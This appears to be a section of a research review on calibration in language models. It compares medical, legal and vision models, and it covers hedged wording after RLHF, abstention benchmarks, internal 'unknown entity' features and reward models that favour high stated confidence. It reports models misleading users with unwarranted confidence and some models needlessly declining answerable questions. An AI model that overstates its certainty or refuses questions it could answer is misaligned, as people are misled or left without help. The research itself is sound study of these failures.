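Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's general chat model, with the UltraMedical version of the same model. In one test, the models were given a hospital note and had to pick the right definition of a medical term from five options. In the other, they had to judge whether a word in a note was jargon that a layperson was unlikely to understand.

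The medical model did worse than the general model on both tests. It chose the right definition 74.1% of the time, against 76.1%, a gap small enough to be chance. On the jargon test, where guessing would give 50%, it scored 53.1% against 58.8%. It was also more overconfident on both. The general model's accuracy roughly matched its confidence, while the medical model's accuracy fell below its confidence when that confidence was high, which is when a doctor would be most inclined to believe it.

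On the jargon test, the medical model was also more confident in its errors than the general model. In the 368 cases where only the medical model was wrong, the average gap between its scores for the two answers was 3.04, which gives the wrong answer a probability of about 95%. In the 197 cases where only the general model was wrong, the average gap was 1.64, which gives a probability of about 84%.

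But the jargon test's answer key is questionable. Every word came from a collection in which experts had marked terms that people with a seventh-grade education would struggle with. Keng and Sun then relabeled a word as ordinary if its medical definition resembled its everyday one, so classifying "addiction" or "tablet" as jargon counted as an error. Of the 368 errors that only the medical model made, 367 were relabeled words it classified as jargon, so its answers often matched the original experts' labels. The definition test has a clearer answer key and is better evidence that the medical model was overconfident, although it shows no reliable difference in accuracy.

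Neither test provides evidence about pretraining text, because *UltraMedical* describes no training on raw documents. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues ran SFT on about 410,000 medical and 190,000 general examples. About half of the medical examples are exam questions, and most of those are synthetic or come from medical textbooks. GPT-4-turbo wrote the answers. When an exam question had an answer key, the developers discarded answers that didn't match it and had GPT-4-turbo try again with solved examples. The model therefore trained on many worked answers that ended in the right letter. Many of these answers may also have contained facts the model didn't know, which is a separate suspected cause of overconfidence.

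Preference training followed, using about 100,000 medical questions. Several models answered each question, and GPT-4 scored the answers. The top-scoring answer became the preferred one, with ties going to GPT-4's own answer, and a random lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. Each question had only one pair, and no pair ranked the same two answers the other way, so DPO had no point at which to stop raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

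The model's official page, Tsinghua C3I Lab's *Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical*, describes the same recipe, but the model's exact parent is unclear. The 2024 paper describes tuning Llama 3 base models, and the official page mentions only Llama 3.1 8B. The metadata in a mirrored copy of the page, Tsinghua C3I Lab's *UltraMedical*, list Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the parent. Keng and Sun therefore compared two post-training recipes if the parent is the base model, or measured the effect of a second round of post-training if it is the Instruct model. Their result supports the post-training explanation either way, but it can't separate the effects of SFT and preference training.

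Keng and Sun also split each model's answers into contributions from its attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and the parts that mattered most were largely the same in both models. They then learned a new weight for each part from training examples. For the medical model, this almost entirely switched off two parts that favored the answer "jargon", and accuracy on the jargon test rose from 53.1% to 56.1%. The same procedure slightly hurt the general model. Medical tuning seems to have strengthened a tendency that the general model already had, much as chat tuning raised the probability of wrong trivia answers that were already leading candidates. The test measured accuracy after reweighting, not calibration, and some of the correction comes from learning to agree with the disputed answer key.

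UltraMedical scores 76.8% on a group of medical question sets, against 71.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and both score 73.0% on MMLU, according to the official page, so it isn't simply a bad medical model. Its training data include exam questions of the same kind, and earlier studies of SFT found good calibration when the test resembled the training examples. The model might therefore be much better calibrated on a licensing exam than on hospital notes, but Keng and Sun didn't test it on exams. They tried to train their own controlled medical version, which would have removed the doubts about UltraMedical's history, but the results were too unreliable to use.

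### More raw medical text

BioMistral (Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues, 2024) is Mistral-7B-Instruct trained further on raw text, 3 billion tokens from about 1.47 million PubMed Central research papers. The paper reports that BioMistral and its parent were both worse calibrated than other open medical models. If so, the medical papers can't be the main cause, because the parent had the problem before that training. Some of the other models also had an advantage in this comparison because their accuracy was so low. PMC-LLaMA 7B averaged 27.8% on the ten medical tests, most of which had four options, and a model near chance can easily have a low calibration error.

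The extra papers changed accuracy unevenly. With three solved examples in the prompt, BioMistral beat its parent on eight of the ten tests, usually by a few points. On PubMedQA, where the answer is yes, no or maybe, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 37.6%. This looks like damage to the model's ability to follow instructions, which Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) note in *IKnow* is a known effect of continuing to pretrain a chat-tuned model on raw text. The drop is hard to explain as lost medical knowledge, since the prompt contains the relevant abstract. Damaged instruction-following could also explain any change in BioMistral's calibration.

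Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, compared BioMistral with Mistral-7B and its instruct version. The models sorted 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts into five roles, such as "methods" or "results". The researchers computed the probability of each label from the probabilities of its tokens, in two ways. For a label with $T$ tokens whose log probabilities sum to $s$,

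$$P_{\text{sum}} \propto \exp(s), \qquad P_{\text{mean}} \propto \exp(s/T)$$

Each set of scores is then scaled so that the five labels add up to 1. For two labels of four tokens each, with sums of −1 and −4, summing gives the better label 95% and averaging per token gives it 68%. Averaging works like a temperature of about 4, so it lowers confidence in almost every answer.

The table shows calibration errors averaged over two prompts and three levels of numerical precision. The accuracy column uses the summed rule.

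| Model | Accuracy | ECE, summed | ECE, averaged per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 45% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 68% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| BioMistral-7B | 67% | 0.10 | 0.29 |

BioMistral is far better calibrated than the instruct model under the summed rule but far worse under the averaged rule. This is probably because the averaged rule gives lower confidence, which helped the overconfident instruct model but made BioMistral, which was already close to calibrated, underconfident.

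The summed rule deserves more weight because, as Rasmussen and Qin point out, it gives the model's actual distribution over the five labels, while averaging is a common shortcut that does not. Under the summed rule, extra medical text did not make BioMistral unusually overconfident. Its error was similar to the base model's, though its accuracy was much higher.

Even this reading is tentative. Rasmussen and Qin call their comparison "not a clean domain-vs-instruction contrast", because BioMistral is based on version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct and they tested it against version 0.3. The setup also favored BioMistral, because an automated search chose both prompts by scoring BioMistral on 100 test sentences, partly for calibration. The instruct model answered without its chat template, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found tuned models worse calibrated than base models with or without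 one. The task also required little clinical judgment, since a model can recognize a "methods" sentence without knowing whether the drug works.

Meditron and Me-LLaMA are Llama 2 models further trained on raw medical text, and one version of Me-LLaMA is also instruction-tuned. *Fact or Guesswork?* (Li et al.) tested them on 3,000 medical facts, each with one true statement and three false ones. Meditron-7B was right 82% of the time and Me-LLaMA-13B 83%, against an average of 68% for the Llama 3 models. Me-LLaMA's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well at confidence levels above 0.5, while Meditron was overconfident at levels between 0.4 and 0.8. The general models varied between overconfidence and underconfidence.

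This is mild evidence against the idea that medical text makes models overconfident. But the researchers did not test Llama 2, the parent of both medical models, so some of the difference could come from Llama 2. The two medical models also had more parameters than some of the general ones. Three in four statements were false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 75%. This makes the Llama 3 average look worse than that of a model that knew nothing, and it exaggerates the medical models' lead.

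### An earlier test on legal text

The cleanest test of extra professional text comes from *Parameter-Efficient Legal Domain Adaptation* (Li, Bhambhoria and Zhu, 2022), which used encoders, an older kind of model that classifies text but doesn't write replies. Encoders learn by filling in masked words and aren't tuned on preferences. The tasks were to sort questions from Reddit's legal advice forum and the more formal Law Stack Exchange by area of law, and to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation.

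The researchers fine-tuned three models on each task, using 256 labeled examples for the forums and 32 for the court. The models were RoBERTa, a general encoder; the same RoBERTa after further training on unlabeled text from the task's own source; and LEGAL-BERT, which other researchers had trained on formal legal documents.

| Task | ECE, RoBERTa | ECE, RoBERTa with extra text | ECE, LEGAL-BERT |
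|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit legal advice | 0.158 | 0.152 | 0.454 |
| Law Stack Exchange | 0.243 | 0.214 | 0.165 |
| Human rights cases | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.245 |

LEGAL-BERT was better calibrated than RoBERTa on the two formal sources but much worse on Reddit. The paper suggests this is because LEGAL-BERT's training text contained little slang or informal language. The result fits the idea that calibration suffers when a question differs from a model's training text, which is a reason to worry about models trained on court judgments and then used to answer clients' questions.

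LEGAL-BERT's ECE of 0.454 on the Reddit task probably comes mostly from underconfidence. The model scored about 70 on F1, a measure that balances missed and false labels, so it was presumably wrong on roughly 30% of questions. An overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate, and 0.454 is well above 30%. LEGAL-BERT may have been underconfident because 256 examples weren't enough for it to learn the task firmly.

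The middle column is the better comparison because the same model went through the same fine-tuning with and without the extra text. The text barely changed calibration on any task. Two of the changes were small improvements, and the human-rights figure varied enough between runs (a standard deviation of 0.12) that it could hide a real effect. The lack of a clear effect in the one setting where only the text differed counts against the pretraining explanation. However, a classifier that picks among 11 areas of law writes no prose, so the extra text could still affect wording without the effect appearing here.

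### Medical models that read images

Some medical models also take X-rays or scans as input. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked four such models 1,179 closed questions about medical images and had them state their confidence.

| Model | Type | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical, tuned by SFT | 44.3% | 49.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | General | 32.7% | 56.4% |
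| Molmo | General | 27.7% | 51.9% |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical, tuned by reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 49.6% |

Du and colleagues conclude that SFT on medical data may harm calibration. That is doubtful as a claim about medical models in general, because MedVLM-R1 has the lowest error of the four models in their table. The gap between medical and general models comes entirely from LLaVA-Med, and the researchers had no copy of LLaVA-Med from before its medical training.

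Another difficulty is that AUROC values near 50% are no better than guessing. If every model said it was 90% sure, one that was right 46% of the time would have an ECE of 44%, and one that was right 62% of the time would have an ECE of 28%. Much of LLaVA-Med's higher calibration error could therefore come from less accurate answers rather than greater confidence.

General models are overconfident about medical images even without medical fine-tuning. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* measured the confidence of eight such models by sampling 20 answers to each question. Average confidence exceeded accuracy in all eight, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 60.5% of the time with an average confidence of 94.3%, and the version four times its size had nearly the same gap. All eight had been through general instruction tuning, so the result doesn't show whether the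 overconfidence came from that tuning or from pretraining text.

Image classifiers show the opposite pattern. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested relatives of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and has no preference training, in more than 1,638 experiments on eye scans, tissue slides and chest X-rays. The versions trained on medical images and captions usually had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the general ones. MedCLIP was a clear exception on X-rays, where BioMedCLIP did better. Sharifdeen and colleagues think the amount and range of training data explain the difference, since BioMedCLIP learned from a much broader collection of biomedical image-text pairs.

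This is only weak evidence against the idea that professional source material makes models overconfident regardless of its content, because the classifiers choose from a short list of diagnoses and Sharifdeen and colleagues found that the errors were often underconfidence. Medical pretraining may have lowered the ECE by making underconfident classifiers more confident.

### Law and finance

For law, the main calibration evidence on models that write answers comes from general models with no special legal training. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) measured the calibration of PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on legal queries. All four were overconfident given how often they invented answers, with PaLM 2 the best calibrated and Llama 2 much the worst. SaulLM would be the natural model to add, since its developers released one version with extra training only on raw legal text and another with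 instruction tuning on top.

The finance models are attractive for the same reason. According to *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025), FinPythia gained an average of 8.3 percentage points over Pythia on financial tasks and kept its general ability on MMLU and TruthfulQA. These results measure accuracy, so they would not show whether the model's confidence rose more than its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues have already measured the calibration of the Pythia base models, so running the same tests on FinPythia would show how 23.9 billion tokens of financial text affected calibration, without any effect from post-training.

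### The comparison that would settle it

A decisive experiment would start from one base model and make four versions of it: the original, one with extra professional text, one with chat tuning, and one with the text followed by the same chat tuning. For each, researchers would compute G, the average confidence minus the accuracy, which unlike the ECE shows the direction of the error. Then

$$\text{text effect} = G_{\text{text}} - G_{\text{base}}, \qquad \text{tuning effect} = G_{\text{tuned}} - G_{\text{base}}$$

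$$\text{interaction} = G_{\text{both}} - G_{\text{text}} - G_{\text{tuned}} + G_{\text{base}}$$

The interaction is the combined effect of extra text and tuning minus the sum of their separate effects. Suppose G is 0.02 for the base model, 0.03 with extra text, 0.20 with tuning and 0.30 with both. The text effect is then 0.01, the tuning effect 0.18 and the interaction 0.09. The extra text barely changes the untuned model but raises G from 0.20 to 0.30 in the tuned one, so a study of untuned models alone would miss most of its effect on overconfidence. The combined account predicts this pattern, because it holds that the text supplies a voice that tuning later selects. A large text effect before any tuning would instead favor the pretraining explanation.

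The experiment needs a few controls:

- A fifth version should get the same amount of extra general text, to separate the effect of professional material from that of more training.
- The chat tuning should come in steps (SFT, then preferences), with a checkpoint after each.
- Some of the questions should concern rules or treatments that have changed since most of the text appeared, because that is where the text should do harm.
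- Researchers should score wording and abstention as well as probabilities.

None of the studies in this section ran this comparison, though some come close. SaulLM has a raw-text version and a tuned version, but its instruction tuning differs from Mistral-7B-Instruct's. *BioMamba* (2024) trained a family of models on biomedical text and then ran SFT, including on yes-or-no medical questions. It judged the raw-text stage by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity improved on medical abstracts at every model size, but it covers every word in a document and can't show whether the model is too sure of its answers. Computing confidence on those yes-or-no questions at each stage would supply part of the missing evidence. Li, Bhambhoria and Zhu ran the half of the comparison that varies the text, but only for classifiers.

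## Hedged wording and "I don't know" before and after tuning

In the models that researchers have compared, RLHF made wording less hedged, and tuning raised the confidence that models state as a number. But SFT and DPO mostly made models more willing than their base versions to say "I don't know".

### Hedges and boosters in GPT-3 and LLaMA-2

The main comparison of wording before and after tuning comes from *Relying on the Unreliable*, which covers models available in 2023. The researchers put 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. With an ordinary exam prompt, only about 5% of the answers included wording that expressed uncertainty or confidence, and the rest were plain statements such as "The answer is (A)". The share rose to 65% with 40 other prompts that asked the model to express its certainty.

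Across the 48 prompts, 20% of the answers contained a booster and 14% a hedge. Answers with a booster were right 53% of the time and answers with a hedge 32%, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. The wording was therefore somewhat informative about accuracy, but nearly half of the answers with a booster were wrong.

To find out where the preference for boosters began, the researchers gave similar prompts to three GPT-3 models at different stages of training. The base model, davinci, used more hedges than boosters, as did text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned on example answers. But text-davinci-003, which had also been through RLHF, used more boosters than hedges. Meta's LLaMA-2 base models also tended to use more hedges, while the tuned versions tended to use more boosters. The smallest LLaMA-2 model in the nine-model test was an exception, with more hedges than boosters.

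In the GPT-3 series, the balance between hedged and emphatic wording changed only at the RLHF stage. The LLaMA-2 comparison can't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF because Meta's tuned models had been through both. Both results are evidence against the idea that pretraining text teaches models to prefer emphatic wording. They are also consistent with the Stack Exchange counts, in which hedges far outnumbered boosters in answers. But most of the prompts asked for an expression of certainty, so the test mainly shows whether a model chooses hedged or emphatic wording when it has to use one of them.

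Without such a request, nearly all the answers were plain, and people take plain answers as certain. The researchers showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on plain replies as often as on replies with boosters, nearly 90% of the time. When the reply opened with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

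A few overconfident answers also had a lasting effect. In a longer game with feedback, one group saw five wrong answers with boosters among the first 20 questions. In later rounds where the wording matched the accuracy, this group made the right choice 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group that had seen five correct answers with needless hedges.

A model can mislead people with plain statements that contain no boosters. A base model that copied such statements from forum answers would mislead them too, so the change from hedges to boosters during RLHF only partly explains why plain answers mislead.

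### What the raters penalized

The researchers traced the change to the preference data. They tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on 183 question-and-reply pairs. Each pair had a question asking for a capital and a reply phrase such as "I think it's". Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with boosters 0.82 and replies with hedges −1.86.

They also counted hedges and boosters in the four datasets on which OpenAssistant had trained the reward model.

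| | In answers that raters chose | In answers that raters rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Boosters | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedges and emphatic wording were both more common in the rejected answers. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain answers 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

If raters didn't reward boosters, it may seem odd that boosters outnumbered hedges after RLHF. The RLHF objective can produce this result. If r(y) is the reward for reply y, the best policy under that objective is

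$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\bigl(r(y)/\beta\bigr)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before RLHF and β is the weight on staying close to it. Suppose that model writes 70% plain answers, 20% hedged and 10% boosted, and that β is 2. With the scores above, the shares change as follows.

| Wording | Reward | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 70% | 95.8% |
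| Booster | 0.82 | 10% | 2.8% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 20% | 1.4% |

After tuning, hedges are 14 times rarer and boosters less than four times rarer, which leaves twice as many boosters as hedges. Training mostly taught the model to write plain statements, but someone who counted only hedges and boosters would conclude that it had taught the model to be emphatic.

The starting shares and β are invented, and neither GPT-3 nor LLaMA-2 was tuned with this reward model, so the example only shows that the mechanism is possible. The differences in the datasets are also small, about half a percentage point for hedges and a quarter of a point for boosters. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so some of its preferences probably didn't come from people. Raters who knew the subject may also have rejected hedged answers because they were worse, since hedged answers were much less accurate than boosted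 ones in the researchers' MMLU test. The reward-model test is better evidence of a bias against doubt itself, because its replies differed only in their wording.

Later comparisons of base and tuned models cover Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and OLMo 3, but they measured stated numbers or abstention instead of counting hedges and boosters. The evidence that RLHF reverses the balance between hedges and boosters therefore still comes from GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, and current developers may instruct their raters differently.

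### Stated confidence and the variety of explanations

In August 2026, Proskurina and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU, ARC-Easy (grade-school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They took the option each model gave the highest probability, put it into a new prompt as the selected answer, and asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that it was correct.

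Tuning raised average stated confidence in all nine cases. For Llama on MMLU, average stated confidence rose from 48% to 92%, while accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. The table gives average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so a positive figure means overconfidence.

| Model | ARC-Easy, base | ARC-Easy, tuned | MMLU, base | MMLU, tuned | CommonsenseQA, base | CommonsenseQA, tuned |
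|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −31.0 | −21.2 | −12.0 | −3.0 | −57.8 | −43.5 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.5 | +10.4 | +25.3 | +31.8 | −9.5 | +23.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −33.0 | +8.2 | −15.9 | +23.4 | −24.0 | +15.2 |

The base models were underconfident on average in eight of the nine cases, and the tuned models were overconfident in six. This supports the post-training explanation for overconfidence in stated numbers. The base models' poor percentages in the test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues may also reflect too little confidence, since that can cause a large calibration error just as too much can. But that test had the models rate all four options, three of them wrong, so its base models may still have been overconfident.

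Tuning lowered the ECE of the models' stated confidence in six of the nine cases, mainly because the base models' stated confidence had been far too low. Llama's ECE fell from 33.0% to 8.5% on ARC-Easy. But the ECE of the models' answer probabilities rose in all nine cases. On MMLU, the tuned Qwen's average stated confidence was only 3 points below its accuracy, but its ECE was 29.8%, so its stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers to trust.

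Proskurina and colleagues also asked each model to reason toward an answer five times and measured how much the five explanations differed. Explanations from the tuned models overlapped more in every case. On a scale where 1 means no overlap, Mistral's score on ARC-Easy fell from 0.81 to 0.63. The tuned models repeated themselves mainly across replies, since individual explanations did not become consistently more repetitive.

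The falls were partly due to the tuned models choosing the same answer more often and writing longer explanations. On CommonsenseQA questions where both versions chose the same answer, with explanations cut to equal length, the falls shrank to 0.07 for Mistral, 0.04 for Qwen and 0.01 for Llama, but were still statistically significant. A user who asks a tuned model the same question five times will probably get five similar arguments, which look like confirmation but add little independent evidence.

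### Why a calibrated base model may never abstain

Calibration concerns the answers a model gives, not how often it declines to answer. For example, the base model that put 60% of its probability on a six-year limitation period can be calibrated without ever writing "I don't know".

A base model writes "I don't know" about as often as people did after similar questions, so it will write it more often on questions that were hard for people. Those aren't necessarily the questions that are hard for the model.

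A base model that rarely says "I don't know" is evidence that this form of overconfidence comes from pretraining, even if the model is well calibrated, because it has had no raters or graded answers to learn the habit from. The main alternative cause is the prompt, since researchers often show base models several solved questions, none of which has "I don't know" as its answer.

### Abstention at each stage of training

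In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured abstention at successive stages of one model's training. They collected more than 35,000 questions that have no good direct answer, because nobody knows it, the question rests on a false premise, or essential facts are missing. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Pointing out the missing weight would count as abstaining. A second language model judged whether each reply abstained, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

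The researchers tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the Tülu 3 checkpoints built from it. Abstention and accuracy on the answerable questions generally rose through SFT and DPO, but abstention then fell after RLVR. The results were similar for the 70-billion-parameter versions. The base model was therefore weak at abstaining before any tuning, and SFT and DPO partly corrected this.

The exception was questions with missing context, on which abstention dropped sharply during SFT and ended below the base model's level. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the tuning data contained few such questions. The drop matters for professional advice, where missing facts are common. The worst results came from MediQ, a medical set from which the researchers had removed every detail about the patient. Chat models abstained on almost none of these questions.

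The gains from SFT and DPO may also be inflated because the Tülu developers included part of another abstention dataset, CoCoNot, in their tuning data, and the benchmark contains the same kind of questions.

Training on checkable answers seems to reduce abstention more generally. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the chat-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite final answer, as would be expected if training rewards definite answers but not "I don't know".

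Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a different design and also found that SFT makes models more likely to abstain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, they added "Unknown" as a third choice to true-or-false logic problems that did have an answer. In the two smallest Gemma 4 models, the tuned versions chose "Unknown" more often than the base versions. On one set of problems, needless abstention rose by about 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained from tuning. At 26 and 31 billion parameters, the base and tuned versions were almost equally likely to choose "Unknown".

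They also examined the internal layers of three versions of OLMo 3 7B. Adding the "Unknown" option raised the log-probability of that word, averaged over the last eight layers, by 4.7 in the base model, 13.9 after SFT and only 0.6 in a version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. In both studies, SFT strengthened the tendency to abstain and reinforcement learning weakened it.

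More abstention doesn't always mean better judgment. Three commercial models, GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, chose an added "Unknown" option in 34.5% of their replies to answerable logic problems, and the option cut accuracy by 19.8 points. An option with an irrelevant label such as "Triangular" had nearly the same effect. Ling and colleagues conclude that models have partly learned to imitate the look of abstention.

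That conclusion fits only some of the cases. When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, the models got 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the models either knew the answer or guessed, they knew about 32% of the answers, since 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66. On the other 68%, choosing "Unknown" may have been a reasonable response to not knowing. The models also chose "Unknown" on 85% of the problems where it was the correct answer.

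The effect almost disappeared with four-option questions. Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a fifth option to 500 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, and the same three models rarely chose it. The last column of the table is the remainder.

| Model | Right answer | "Unknown" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.6% | 0.6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 79.9% | 2.5% | 17.6% |
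| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 94.3% | 1.0% | 4.7% |

The models gave a wrong answer five to eleven times as often as they chose "Unknown". A student in an exam without penalties would do the same, and a right answer was always on the list. But a doctor using one of these models would be wrong to take a low rate of "Unknown" as a sign that it knew the material. Developers haven't released base versions of all three models, so the test can't show whether they learned to avoid "Unknown" from exam text or from tuning.

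Models' willingness to abstain also varies with question format when the questions are about research papers. *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (2024) measured how often models switched from answering to abstaining when researchers removed the passage containing the answer. Vicuna switched more readily than LLaMA-2, which has had less instruction tuning. So did GPT-4o, especially on two biomedical sets of yes-or-no questions. Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, abstained readily on other questions but never switched on the yes-or-no ones. Instruction tuning can evidently teach a model to abstain on one kind of question while it still answers every question of another kind.

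Developers can train models specifically to abstain, but *DeclineCraft* (2026) found that models trained this way also declined many questions they could have answered.

### Signals of ignorance inside base models

A base model may hold information about what it doesn't know even if its output seldom shows it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such information in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

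They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of them active at once. Across all four types of entity, some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. The feature for unknown entities responded to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and the one for known entities to "LeBron James". The autoencoders learned these features from the base model, before any chat tuning.

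To see whether the chat version used the same features, the researchers asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and changed the features while it processed them. They also changed randomly chosen features as a comparison. Strengthening the feature for unknown entities made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost every question, and removing that feature made it decline far less often. Strengthening the feature for known entities made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without the change. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

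The features seem to work partly by controlling how the model looks up facts. Later attention heads normally read information from an entity's name, and strengthening the feature for unknown entities made those heads attend less to the name.

According to Google's report on Gemma 2, the tuning data included examples that encourage the model to decline when it would otherwise make something up. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this tuning taught the model to decline in response to a signal it already had. If so, the model learned to recognize unfamiliar names in pretraining, but learned to respond with "I don't know" mainly in post-training. The combined account of overconfidence predicts that such a signal survives tuning.

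The evidence has limits. The researchers used a strong intervention, around twice the normal size of the network's activity at that point. They also warn that recognizing entities doesn't imply other kinds of self-knowledge. When they asked the chat model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones, and the features changed this only slightly.

Recognizing names would probably help most with invented citations, since a model could detect that a case name is unfamiliar. It would help much less with the Indian rule on specific performance, because the Specific Relief Act is a familiar name and the model's mistake is relying on an old version of it.

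### The internal choice between answering and abstaining

Even a model that has been tuned to abstain often answers when it shouldn't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how the decision forms inside ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the model's scores for possible first tokens just before it began to reply:

$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

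Here $z_{c^*}$ is the highest score of any token that would begin an answer, and $z_{a^*}$ is the highest score of any token that would begin an abstention, such as the first word of "I don't know". A positive margin means the model leans toward answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its leading answer token was about 26 times as probable as its leading abstention token.

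The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases, so the choice was nearly always settled before the first word. When an unanswerable question was paired at random with an answerable one, the unanswerable question had the lower margin 81% of the time on average. Still, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

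Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of the network responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward block. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, with added pressure to close the gates in one run and to open them in another. Parts whose gates stayed open in the first run promote answering, and parts whose gates stayed closed in the second promote abstaining. About 5% of the parts in a typical model fell into one of these two groups.

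The parts of the models that promote answering act mostly in the earlier layers, where their effects add up. The parts that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the lean toward answering. Amplifying the answering parts tenfold removed nearly all needless abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining parts even a thousandfold hardly reduced the number of unanswerable questions the models tried to answer.

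The parts also held information that the final margin did not use. A small classifier that read their activity was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the margin at deciding whether to answer, and it made 2.5 times fewer needless abstentions. So the failure is partly that the model does not fully use information about uncertainty that is already present in its network.

This study can't show where the early lean toward answering comes from, because all ten models had been instruction-tuned. Pretraining may have created the lean, and SFT may have added the late correction. The OLMo 3 results fit this idea, since SFT made the late rise in the probability of "Unknown" much larger than in the base model. But the base model also had some rise, and the two studies used different models and questions. Several of the ten models, including Llama 3.1 8B, have public base versions. If the same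 gating test on those versions showed the early lean but a weak or missing late correction, that would be good evidence that the tendency to answer comes from pretraining.

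## Experiments that change one stage of training

Nguyen and colleagues found an early lean toward answering in ten instruction-tuned models but couldn't tell which stage of training had produced it. Researchers can answer that kind of question by training two copies of one checkpoint in the same way, except for one deliberate change. Any large difference between the copies must then come from that change.

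Comparing finished models can't show which stage of training causes overconfidence, because the models differ in many ways at once. Even comparing checkpoints from before and after a single stage leaves several possible causes. Supervised fine-tuning, for example, changes the format, length and tone of a model's answers and also teaches it facts.

An experiment that changes one factor in training shows what effect that factor can have in the researchers' setup, usually a model of about 7 billion parameters answering short questions. How much the factor contributes to a commercial chatbot's overconfidence depends on the developer's data, which outsiders rarely see.

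### Reward models that favor high confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reward models used in RLHF favor high stated confidence. They added a confidence score to each response in pairs from RewardBench, where one response in each pair is known to be better. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores from 0 to 3. They then retrained a reward model for Llama 3 8B to correct its bias and tested it again.

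| What the reward model compared | What it preferred | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better and worse responses, no confidence scores | The better response | 83% | 82% |
| Better response with low confidence, worse one with high | The better response | 48% | 69% |
| The same good response with high and low confidence | High confidence | 97% | 64% |
| The same bad response with high and low confidence | High confidence | 94% | 38% |

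Before the correction, a high number nearly always won, even on a bad response. To correct this, Leng and colleagues added random high and low scores to existing preference pairs and trained the reward model with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr)$$

Here R is the reward, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, and h and l are the high and low scores. The loss falls when the reward model gives a higher reward to high confidence on chosen responses and to low confidence on rejected ones.

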